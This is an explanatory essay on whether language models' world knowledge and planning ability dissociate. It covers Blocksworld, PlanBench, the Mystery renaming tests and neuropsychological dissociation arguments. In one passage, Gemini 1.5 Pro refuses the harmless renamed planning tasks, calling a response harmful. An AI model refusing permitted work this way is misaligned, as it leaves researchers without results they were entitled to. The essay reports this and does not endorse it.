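# World knowledge and planning ability in language models: whether they come apart, and what follows

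## World knowledge, world models and planning: definitions and an example

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and from that text they learn a great deal about how ordinary things work. A model asked how to stack blocks can explain that a covered block must be uncovered before it is lifted and that towers are built from the bottom up. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. This seems to require little more than that explanation, but models in 2023 often failed at it. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the rules of a block-stacking game and 600 tasks with three to five blocks, and only about a third of its plans worked. Of 50 people who each tried one of the tasks, 39 succeeded. Newer models have closed much of the gap. *Frontier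 Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the best of them matched dedicated planning programs on hard tasks. It is still unclear whether the earlier models failed because they had less knowledge of blocks than their explanations suggested, or because knowing how a world works and planning in it may be separate abilities.

### What a planning task is

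The simplest kind of planning, which researchers call classical planning, assumes one agent, a fully known starting point and actions whose outcomes are certain. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, define a task in this setting as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩ of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain D contains a set of facts that can be true or false and a set of actions. A state s is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action a comes with three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts add(a) that it makes true, and the facts del(a) that it makes false. The agent may take a in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is then

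s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. It starts from s₀ = I and is valid if pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i and G ⊆ sₙ. That is, every action must be allowed when the agent takes it, and the last state must satisfy the goal. An otherwise well-formed plan can therefore fail only by containing a forbidden action or by ending without reaching the goal. Validity does not depend on length, so a longer plan counts as much as the shortest one unless the task also asks for an optimal plan. Researchers like planning as a test largely because a program can check both conditions.

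Planning researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for the International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. A PDDL description has a domain file, which lists the possible relations between objects and the available actions, and a task file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The domain file defines actions with variables, so one rule for "pick up x" applies to every block. These rules, which specify each action's preconditions and effects, form the domain's action model.

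### Blocksworld and the Sussman anomaly

Blocksworld is the field's standard toy domain. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) traces it to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program, which rearranged blocks in response to typed English commands. A hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table with room for all of them. A block is "clear" if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. Most studies use a version with four actions.

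| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table; hand empty | Hand holds x | x is clear and on the table; hand empty |
| Put down x | Hand holds x | x is clear and on the table; hand empty | Hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | Hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand empty | Hand holds x; y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand empty | Hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand empty |

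The facts in the last column cause most of the difficulty, as a three-block task from Gerald Sussman's doctoral research in the early 1970s shows. Block C sits on A, and B is next to them on the table. The goal is to build a tower with A on B and B on C, which can be done in six actions.

| Step | Action | State afterwards | Goal facts that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; hand empty | none |
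| 1 | Unstack C from A | A and B on the table; hand holds C | none |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table; hand empty | none |
| 3 | Pick up B | A and C on the table; hand holds B | none |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; hand empty | B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | B on C; C on the table; hand holds A | B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; hand empty | both |

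No shorter plan exists. C must be moved off A before A can be moved, B must be put on C, and A must be put on B. Each of these three moves takes two actions, so any plan needs at least six.

The obvious approach, which planning programs of the time used, is to finish one half of the goal before starting the other, but the agent then has to undo some of its work to reach the full goal. If it first puts A on B, it takes C off A, puts C down, picks up A and stacks it on B. It must then take A off again to move B onto C. If it first puts B on C, it can do so at once, but C is still on A, so it has to dismantle the three-block tower to free A. Either order can still lead to a valid plan, of ten actions at best, but an agent that won't undo a goal it has already achieved gets stuck. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* describes the anomaly as a need to destroy a subgoal and restore it later.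 That is true of this approach, but the six-action plan alternates between the two halves and never undoes either.

A simple recipe solves every Blocksworld task of this kind: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. On Sussman's task, the recipe produces the six actions listed in the table. Corrêa and colleagues often found this recipe in the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a valid Blocksworld plan, even a long one, does not prove that whoever wrote it searched for it.

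### Four abilities in one task

The everyday terms "knowing the world" and "planning" cover at least four different abilities, and Sussman's task requires all of them, or a recipe that substitutes for some. The first is the ability to state facts, such as that towers need a base or that a covered block can't be moved. This is world knowledge in the ordinary sense, and a person can have plenty of it without knowing the exact rules of this game, such as whether the hand may carry two blocks at once. The second is knowledge of the action model, which means knowing the whole table of actions, including the easily forgotten fact that stacking A on B makes B unavailable. The third is state tracking, which means applying those rules repeatedly, so that after four actions one still knows that A is clear and the hand is empty. One early tracking mistake can make every later judgement wrong.

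None of this determines which action to take. At the start of Sussman's task, the rules permit two actions, unstacking C and picking up B. A model could predict the outcome of each perfectly without showing that picking up B and stacking it on C leads to a detour. Finding that out requires search, which means simulating a sequence of actions, checking where it ends, and going back if it ends badly. Three blocks have only 22 possible states, counting those in which the hand holds a block. Five blocks have 866 and ten have more than 100 million, so as blocks are added, the search soon has to be selective about which sequences to follow.

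An action model together with state tracking makes up a world model, in the sense of anything that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Usage varies a good deal. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and even to policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Zhu writes the predictive kind of model as p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next observation given the history so far and an action, and a policy as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of an action given the history and a task g. The task appears only in the policy, because what an action does normally has nothing to do with what anyone wants. Zhu adds that choosing actions well often requires some implicit grasp of their consequences, which is a reason to expect the two to be linked even where they are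 distinct. (Zhu also calls a policy an "action model", a different use of the phrase from the one in planning research.)

Researchers divide planning ability in different ways. Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) separate knowing which actions exist and what they do from choosing suitable actions and putting them in order. They argue that language models are strong at the first and very bad at the second, and that wedding plans and recipes look impressive because they require hardly any selection or ordering. *What's the Plan?* (2024) finds that models of its time fell short in both search and world modelling. If that is right, their knowledge of actions and effects was also deficient. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) identifies state tracking and recovery from bad choices as the demands of longer Blocksworld tasks, while *ACPBench* (2024) splits the reasoning behind planning into seven separately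 testable tasks.

We can rarely tell from a failed plan which ability the model lacked. In one task from the 2023 study, block a sat on b, d sat on c, and the goal was to put c on a. GPT-4 proposed to unstack a from b, put a down, pick up c and stack c on a. The third action is illegal because d is still on c. Three explanations fit this plan equally well. GPT-4 may have ignored the precondition that c be clear, forgotten that d was on c, or followed the worked example in the prompt, whose plan had the same four kinds of action in the same order.

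GPT-4's prompt included the precondition, and most planning benchmarks for language models likewise supply the action model in the prompt. The PlanBench prompts, for example, open with a plain-English description of what the hand can do and when. This is deliberate, because with everyday tasks and no stated rules, nobody can tell whether a model is planning or retrieving a plan from its training data. A low score therefore shows a failure to use supplied rules and gives little evidence about what the network has stored. Stored knowledge can still play a part, since words like "block" and "pick up" have associations. Researchers therefore also use obfuscated tasks, which keep the structure and replace the names. In one version "pick up" becomes "attack" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony"; in another every name is a random string.

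### Pretraining and reasoning training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Developers split a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a network to predict each token from those before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the network gives its tokens, p(x₀, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁), and training adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability for the texts in the collection. This objective doesn't mention states or actions, but the texts often describe what people did and what happened next, so learning regularities about actions and their consequences helps the network predict them. Zhu stresses that predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate prediction when someone does something unusual, or over many steps. Training promotes valid plans even less directly, because it rewards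 predicting the likely next token whether or not the plan it belongs to would work.

Reasoning training comes after pretraining. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes a long chain of thought, which is intermediate working in ordinary text, and then an answer. The developers collect many attempts, score them, and adjust the weights to make the kind of text that led to right answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of the examples used in pretraining. When planning, the model can use its chain of thought to record the state after each action and to try a different sequence of actions if one fails, before it gives an answer. Corrêa and colleagues think this sort of training likely explains why OpenAI's GPT-5 plans so much better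 than its predecessor GPT-4.1. That seems plausible, but the two commercial products may differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. The comparison also doesn't show whether the improvement was in tracking states, in search, or in the stock of recipes.

### Classical planners

A classical planner is a program that receives a complete action model, a start state and a goal, and searches for a plan. Many planners search forward from the start state. They list the actions that the rules allow, compute the state each would produce, continue from the most promising one and keep a record of the states already seen. To judge how promising a state is, many planners solve an easier version of the task in which nothing ever becomes false. In that version of Sussman's task, the hand still counts as empty after it has lifted C, so putting C down is unnecessary and five actions are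 enough. This estimate takes little computation and is close to the six actions that the real task requires.

A planner that searches systematically has two guarantees that a language model lacks. It is sound, meaning that it returns only valid plans, and complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Large tasks can require far more of both than is available. Both guarantees are relative to the action model. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) notes that Fast Downward, a widely used planner, depends on precisely written PDDL files. If a file omits the rule that a covered block cannot be lifted, the planner may return a physically impossible plan. Renaming the blocks and actions does not affect the planner, because it does not use the meanings of the names. Fast Downward has no general knowledge of blocks, tables or hands,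 yet in 2023 it easily solved the small tasks on which GPT-4, trained on large amounts of text, mostly failed.

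## What a dissociation between two abilities can show

The comparison of GPT-4 with Fast Downward follows an argument that neuropsychologists have used since the 1950s to study the mind through the effects of brain damage. A dissociation occurs when someone does well at one task and badly at another, and a double dissociation occurs when a second person shows the reverse. GPT-4 and Fast Downward together form a double dissociation between general knowledge and planning.

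This pair shows that a machine can plan without general knowledge, but it shows very little about how knowledge and planning relate inside a language model, because the two programs have different designs. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) sets out the assumptions neuropsychologists make to get around this problem. They assume that the mind consists of partly independent components, that all healthy people have the same components, and that brain damage can impair or remove components but can't add any. On these assumptions, two patients with different injuries provide evidence about the same design. Language models probably don't meet these assumptions, because developers train different models in different ways, and training adds abilities as well as removing them.

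### Single dissociations and difficulty

A single dissociation may mean only that one task is harder. The psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats ran a complex maze badly after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half. This is no reason to think that rats have separate brain systems for simple and complex mazes. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that allows normal walking but not running.

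The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four models use a single resource r both to predict what actions do and to plan. Each model's prediction score is 2r, with a maximum of 100, and its planning score is 2r − 100, with a minimum of 0.

| Model | Shared resource r | Prediction score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 75 | 100 | 50 |
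| C | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 50 | 0 |

Model C predicts perfectly and cannot plan at all, although both tasks depend on a single ability. If a developer improved C until it matched A, a model that already understood its world would seem to have gained a separate ability to plan, when the only change was that r had doubled. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts. No value of r gives the reverse pattern. Chater and Ganis (1991) explain that damage severe enough to impair the easier task must impair the harder one even more, because the harder task demands more of the same system.

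### Why a double dissociation seemed stronger

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 to deal with this problem. Damage to the temporal lobes made it hard for patients to tell things apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if they could still do so by touch, sight might simply be more vulnerable to that damage. He wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble telling things apart by touch but could do so normally by sight.

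Two memory patients show how a second case can be evidence against a theory that fits the first. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, a man known as HM could still repeat six digits but couldn't form new long-term memories. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. On that theory, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and more, so it can fail alone. After a severe head injury, another man, KF, could recall only the first of two digits he heard, but he formed new long-term memories normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF, Shallice told her that such a case was "theoretically impossible". Because of KF's results, researchers moved towards theories in which information can enter long-term memory by a separate route.

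Planning may depend on prediction in the way long-term memory was thought to depend on short-term memory. If planning requires both an accurate world model and search, we should expect some systems to predict well but plan badly, and finding them would not be evidence against the dependence. The counterpart of KF, which would be evidence against it, is a system that plans well in a world it cannot predict. Researchers have since reported this pattern in some fine-tuned models.

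Shallice also showed that a loosely defined double dissociation can arise when patients differ only in how much they have of a single resource. Suppose patient A scores 95 on one task and 70 on another, while patient B scores 10 and 30. Each does better on a different task, but A beats B on both, so A may simply have more of the resource, provided that scores on the first task fall faster as it runs out. Shallice therefore required that A beat B on one task and B beat A on the other. A single resource cannot produce this pattern if having more of it never lowers either score, because each patient would need to have more of it than the other.

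### Objections and replies

That argument fails if a single process helps with one task and hinders the other. For example, a habit of writing long answers might help a language model plan but lower its score on a test that requires a one-word prediction. In 1988 the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern, the reversed association, which Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) define in *Beyond Existence* as a combination of two findings. The scores on both tasks rise between one pair of conditions, and one score rises while the other falls between another pair. A single process can't produce both findings if its effect on each task is always in one direction, because the two scores would then always move together or always move in opposite directions.

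Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that the processes behind a reversed association must be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij disprove this with an example. Let the score on one task be t₁ = p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the strengths of two processes, and let p₁ determine p₂ through p₂ = −p₁². Then t₁ = p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on the other task always rises with p₁, the two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions. So a reversed association can reveal two processes even when one determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij add that an ordinary crossing is enough to rule out a single process if researchers can assume that strengthening that process always improves both scores. That assumption is often reasonable for prediction and planning, but even then a crossing would not show that the two are independent.

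David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) challenged the inference from a double dissociation to separate components. His artificial neural network read words by way of their meaning. One pathway produced a first approximation of the meaning, and a second, looping pathway refined it. Both handled every word. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections that carried the spelling forward, the network became much worse at abstract words than at concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections into the loop, it did worse on concrete words. As Davies explains, concrete words have more features of meaning, and during training the network had come to rely more on the loop for them. The network had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. The double dissociation reflected a real division in the network, between two pathways with different jobs.

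Malharin and colleagues repeated the exercise with a simpler network, making 100 copies and removing connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired most copies more on abstract words than on concrete words, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite pattern. This test was looser than Shallice's because it counted any copy that was more impaired on one kind of word and did not require the scores of two copies to cross.

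Chance alone can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett argued that apparent cases in their network were just the extremes of a bell curve. Plunkett and Bandelow later made 13,720 damaged copies of a network that had learned English plurals and past tenses, removing a random 1% of the connections from each. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse.

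Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed the inference to be a proof. Like other scientists, they look for the best explanation, and a double dissociation D can favour a theory with two components, T₂, over a theory with one, T₁:

Pr(T₂ | D) / Pr(T₁ | D) = [Pr(D | T₂) / Pr(D | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's counts to estimate Pr(D | T₁), the chance that two damaged copies picked at random form such a pair, at about 1.3 in a million. If two-component networks produce the pattern more often, the pattern supports T₂, though other evidence may still favour T₁ overall. This reply seems right, but the estimate applies only to pairs picked at random. Researchers who compare dozens of language models on dozens of tests and report the most striking pair will find some dissociations by luck.

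Chater (2003) concluded that double dissociation isn't a reliable general method for finding the mind's structure. He also thought that a single dissociation can sometimes be informative. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, which is hard to explain with certain network models of reading.

### Patients with preserved knowledge and poor planning

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, but had severe difficulty organising several simple jobs over 15 to 30 minutes. In one test, they had to divide their time among six tasks. In the other, they ran errands in a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to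 know to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. They typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation. They argued that the patients formed intentions but failed to reactivate them later without a reminder, which would mean that they had more trouble carrying out a plan than finding one.

The case of an architect with damage to his right prefrontal cortex is closer to the question about language models. Researchers asked him to redesign their laboratory and gave the same task to a healthy architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the task, remarked that it was very simple, and used his professional knowledge skilfully to set out the problem. But he could not move from setting out the problem to solving it, and he began a preliminary design only two-thirds of the way through the session.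 His knowledge and his planning concerned the same domain, which makes the comparison unusually good. However, this is a single dissociation in one person, and producing a design may require more of the same ability than setting out what the design must achieve.

Planning itself may be more than one ability. In another study, 56 Vietnam veterans with penetrating brain injuries and 14 healthy people planned trips and solved a tower puzzle, which involves moving discs between pegs, much like moving blocks in Blocksworld. Eighteen veterans with damage near the front of the right prefrontal cortex planned trips poorly but did normally on the puzzle. So in people, a good score on a task like Blocksworld does not guarantee good planning on other tasks.

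### Mahowald and colleagues on language models

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. It distinguishes formal linguistic competence, command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. It bases this distinction on evidence from the human brain. People with global aphasia lose almost all language, but some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can still speak but lose world knowledge, such as the typical color of a pumpkin, and they do badly on tests of this knowledge even when the tests use pictures. Brain scans also fit the distinction, since the regions that respond to sentences don't respond to arithmetic or logic.

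Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. GPT-3, for example, wrote grammatical text but could not add three-digit numbers, though it could add two-digit ones. This is a single dissociation, so it may only show that grammar is easier to learn from text than arithmetic is. The distinction is now more useful than the scores, because the examples predate reasoning-trained models.

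A world model can be divided into world knowledge and situation tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date account of objects, people and events as a text unfolds. A language model that names the wrong person as the first on the moon lacks a fact. If it writes "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown", it has lost track of the situation, and more facts about dogs would not help.

The four functional capacities that the paper examines are formal reasoning, world knowledge, situation tracking and social reasoning. Planning isn't one of them, and the nearest is formal reasoning, which includes solving novel problems. Situation tracking corresponds closely to state tracking in a planning task, but knowledge of a game's exact rules doesn't fit neatly under either world knowledge or situation tracking. Evidence for the paper's distinctions is therefore not yet evidence that planning is separate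 from a world model.

Mahowald and colleagues also speculate that models with humanlike command of language will need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, either built in by designers or developed through training. They concede that a system without this division could in principle behave the same way. Plaut's network is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because its internal division did not match the division between its tasks.

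### Requirements for a language-model study

To separate prediction from planning in a language model, researchers first have to match the two tests for difficulty. Predicting the result of one action takes one step, while writing a ten-action plan requires tracking ten. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even if it has no weakness in search. A fairer comparison for planning is a test in which the model works out the state after ten given actions. Researchers can also vary the length of both tests and check whether the scores of two models cross.

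The tests of world knowledge and planning should use the same domain, with the same rules and names. A model that can describe a kitchen but can't plan in Blocksworld may just know more about kitchens. If only the planning test replaces familiar names with strange ones, the names may cause the gap in scores. Mahowald and colleagues also warn that training on a task, or on the test items, can raise scores. A model trained on Blocksworld plans but not on Blocksworld predictions could show a dissociation that reflects only its training.

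The hardest part is finding a measure of each ability that doesn't depend on the other. Whether a plan is valid depends on state tracking as well as planning. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the model the correct state after every action, so that its errors don't build up. To measure prediction, they can use sequences of actions that serve no goal, so that the model can't guess the outcome from its familiarity with typical plans. But even a model that is always given the current state must predict where its actions would lead in order to choose well, unless it already knows a procedure for the task.

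## Plan-generation benchmarks before reasoning training, 2022–2024

The first large tests of planning in language models mostly required models to produce whole plans, so they measured state tracking and search together. The models tested range from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to the strongest models of mid-2024 that had no reasoning training, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the argument over whether language models plan or only remember plans grew largely out of these tests.

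### PlanBench

In the summer of 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began testing GPT-3 on tasks like those of the International Planning Competition. At the time, most claims that language models could plan rested on anecdotes. The group turned its tests into PlanBench, a benchmark that generates tasks and grades the answers automatically.

A generator produces random start states and goals for a PDDL domain, and fixed templates turn every fact and action into English. The prompt contains the rules, usually one solved example, and the new task. The model has to write each action on its own line so that a program can translate the plan back into PDDL and pass it to the plan validator VAL. An answer counts as wrong if the program can't extract a plan from it.

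The main test set is the 600 Blocksworld tasks that GPT-4 mostly failed, which take between 2 and 16 actions to solve. A second domain, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck within cities and by aeroplane between them. GPT-4 did worse there, solving 14% of 200 tasks after seeing one example. In all, PlanBench has about 26,250 prompts of eight kinds. Valmeekam and colleagues reported these Blocksworld scores for GPT-4:

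| Kind of task | What the model must do | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a valid plan | 34.3% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write the cheapest valid plan | 33% |
| Plan verification | Judge whether a plan works and, if not, name a fault | 58.6% |
| Reasoning about plan execution | Give the state after a series of allowed actions | 31.8% |
| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |
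| Plan generalisation | Extend the pattern of an example plan to a new task | 28.2% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a task using the first part of a plan in the prompt | 65.3% |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example task again with its goal reworded | 58–87% |

GPT-4 did best on tasks where the prompt already contained much of the answer. It did surprisingly poorly on plan execution, which requires tracking the state but not choosing actions. It gave the correct state in 191 of 600 cases, slightly fewer than the 206 in which it wrote a valid plan. This is hard to reconcile with the group's view that language models are strong on what actions do and weak only at selecting and ordering them, since GPT-4 often failed to apply rules stated in the prompt. However, the two scores aren't matched for difficulty, because a correct state must include every block, while a plan can work even if the model has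 lost track of irrelevant blocks.

### One task in two wordings

To find out how much the scores depended on familiar words, the group wrote Mystery Blocksworld, a version that replaces those words with misleading ones. The idea came from Drew McDermott, who put disguised domains into the 1998 planning competition to check that the programs did not rely on knowledge of particular domains. Here is one task in both wordings, with its shortest plan.

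| | Plain wording | Mystery wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the red block is on top of the blue block | object a craves object b |
| | the yellow block is on top of the orange block | object d craves object c |
| | the red block is clear | province object a |
| | the yellow block is clear | province object d |
| | the blue block is on the table | planet object b |
| | the orange block is on the table | planet object c |
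| | the hand is empty | harmony |
| Goal | the orange block is on top of the red block | object c craves object a |
| Plan | unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block | feast object d from object c |
| | put down the yellow block | succumb object d |
| | pick up the orange block | attack object c |
| | stack the orange block on top of the red block | overcome object c from object a |

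The Mystery prompt also lists the rules in the new vocabulary. For example, attacking an object requires "province" and "planet" to be true of it and "harmony" to hold. In the original vocabulary, the block must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty.

With the plain wording and one solved example, GPT-4 found a valid plan of six actions, two of them unnecessary because they moved the red block to the table. With the Mystery wording, it began with the same unnecessary detour and then attacked object d, which is illegal because "planet" isn't true of d. This is equivalent to trying to pick up the yellow block from the table while it was sitting on the orange one. The plan's last action, feasting c from a, required c to crave a already, which was the goal. In a third version, in which random strings replaced the names, GPT-4's plan began with the same three actions and failed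 at the same point, so that error didn't depend on the Mystery names. The names may have misled GPT-4 in the last action, though, since feasting sounds like a way to satisfy a craving.

### Results by model

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten models without reasoning training on the same 600 tasks. The table adds two older models from the group's 2023 study and gives the number of tasks each model solved.

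| Model | Plain, one example | Plain, no example | Mystery, one example | Mystery, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | not tested | 0 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |

By 2024 the best model solved more than 60% of the plain tasks, but no model solved 5% of the Mystery tasks. Without an example, most models solved no Mystery tasks. Progress on tasks with familiar names hardly carried over to tasks with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4, the oldest of the ten models, had the highest Mystery score. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because it refused to answer on the grounds that a response would be harmful.

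The two English prompts differ in content as well as names. The Mystery prompt lists every fact that an action makes true or false, while the plain prompt leaves the reader to infer that lifting a block uncovers the one beneath it. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 both versions in PDDL, where only the names differ. Without an example, GPT-4 solved 106 plain tasks and 3 Mystery tasks, so the names alone affect its performance.

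### Kambhampati's explanation

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, attributes this pattern to what he calls approximate retrieval. He argues that, unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training text. This makes the model good at producing new text but unreliable at exact recall. Planning often requires a computationally intensive search, and Kambhampati sees no reason in how these models are trained or used to expect them to carry one out.

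A correct plan isn't enough to show that a model has planned, because the model may have pieced it together from similar plans. Kambhampati compares this to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested the reasoning of the first candidates who heard it, but now it mostly shows who has practised interview questions. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 could likewise have come from planning or from retrieval over a larger body of text. Renaming the actions and objects makes retrieval harder without changing the search problem. GPT-4's score collapsed after the renaming, so Kambhampati concludes that the improvement came from retrieval.

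Kambhampati also returns to the group's distinction between knowing actions and ordering them. He counts standard recipes and plans that worked before as knowledge too, and thinks many papers have mistaken such knowledge for executable plans, whose steps must not interfere with each other. Either the tasks in those papers had few interactions between steps, or people corrected the plans along the way. He also cites travel guidebooks that sellers had mostly extracted from language models, which disappointed buyers who had expected to use them.

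Some of the group's other results fit this account. Instruct-GPT3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, failed many of the tasks it had previously solved when the group replaced the example in its prompt with another. But the account can also accommodate results that seem to count against it. Further training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks raised the number of test tasks GPT-3 solved from 6 to 122 out of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues called this a limited improvement, and Kambhampati argues that even a larger one would only show that training had turned planning into retrieval from memory. If success after training always counts as retrieval, the account needs an independent test of whether a model is retrieving, and the main test he offers is renaming.

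### What the renaming test shows

A system that used only the rules in the prompt would do equally well with either wording. The models did not, so their success on the plainly worded tasks depended on something they had learned about the words in pretraining. They could rarely plan without familiarity with the domain, and often failed even with it. This is evidence against their having a general planning ability that worked independently of their knowledge.

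The test doesn't show how the familiar names helped the models. They may have helped them retrieve plans, as Kambhampati thinks, but they may also have helped with state tracking. If one block is on another, the lower one is obviously covered. In the Mystery version, nothing about one object craving another suggests that the second lacks "province". A model has to learn the whole action model from the prompt, and if it fails, even a perfect search won't produce a valid plan.

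Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tried to narrow this down by giving GPT-4 the Mystery prompt along with a translation back into the plain vocabulary. GPT-4 could solve about a third of the plain tasks and was good at translating, so it should have come close to that level if it could combine the two abilities, but it solved only 10%. This shows that GPT-4 could not reliably combine translation with planning, but it doesn't establish that its planning was retrieval.

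Another analysis suggests that poor state tracking wasn't the only problem. Valmeekam and colleagues re-evaluated GPT-4's plain Blocksworld plans under relaxed rules that allowed every action and never made a fact false. About 39% of the plans still failed because they lacked an action needed to achieve some part of the goal. Forgetting that a block was covered or that the hand was full cannot alone explain these failures, since the relaxed rules ignore such mistakes.

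The study's human participants saw only the plain wording. Of the 39 who succeeded, 35 found a shortest plan, and the 11 who failed all included a forbidden action in their plans. Because they were not tested on Mystery Blocksworld, the results do not show that the collapse there is unique to language models. I expect people would also do worse with unfamiliar names, especially without paper, though many could probably recover by writing out what each word stands for.

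The random-string version removes the misleading meanings, and GPT-4 did even worse on it, solving 12 tasks with an example and none without one. So misleading meanings can't be the main cause of the collapse. But random 16-character strings also put a model at a disadvantage, because it has to process each one as many small tokens. Using several sets of names is a better check. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty sets, including kitchen words such as "chop" and "season" and invented words such as "grample".

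### Prompt format and working space

The prompt also affected the scores. Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved twice as many plain tasks in English as in PDDL. Adding an example cut Llama 3 70B's score from 205 to 76 but raised Gemini 1 Pro's from 3 to 68. A low score may therefore underestimate what a model could do with a better prompt.

Many of the prompts also didn't let the model work through the problem before answering. The version without an example included an instruction to give only the actions in the plan. A model of this kind does about the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the task is, so it had to choose a first action without trying out alternatives in writing. A person might also do badly if they had to dictate a 16-step plan immediately.

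Valmeekam and colleagues tested part of this objection. They gave GPT-4 an example in which each action came with the state before it, the reason it was allowed and the state after it, and told it to answer in the same way. With this extra space, GPT-4 solved 214 plain tasks instead of 206, and 54 Mystery tasks instead of 26. On the Mystery task in the table above, it correctly copied the start state, which did not include "planet object d". It then claimed that "planet" was true of d, applied the "attack" action to d, and eventually declared the plan valid. The state it needed to check was in the text it had just written, so a lack of memory can't explain the mistake.

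But this format only helps a model follow a single sequence of actions. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that such step-by-step prompts suit planning badly because they don't encourage a model to explore several paths or go back and correct an early mistake. The objection seems at least partly right. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, which had reasoning training, solved 52.8% of the same Mystery tasks without an example. Because o1-preview differed from the earlier models in both training and working space, this result can't show how much they would have gained from more space alone.

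### Worked examples

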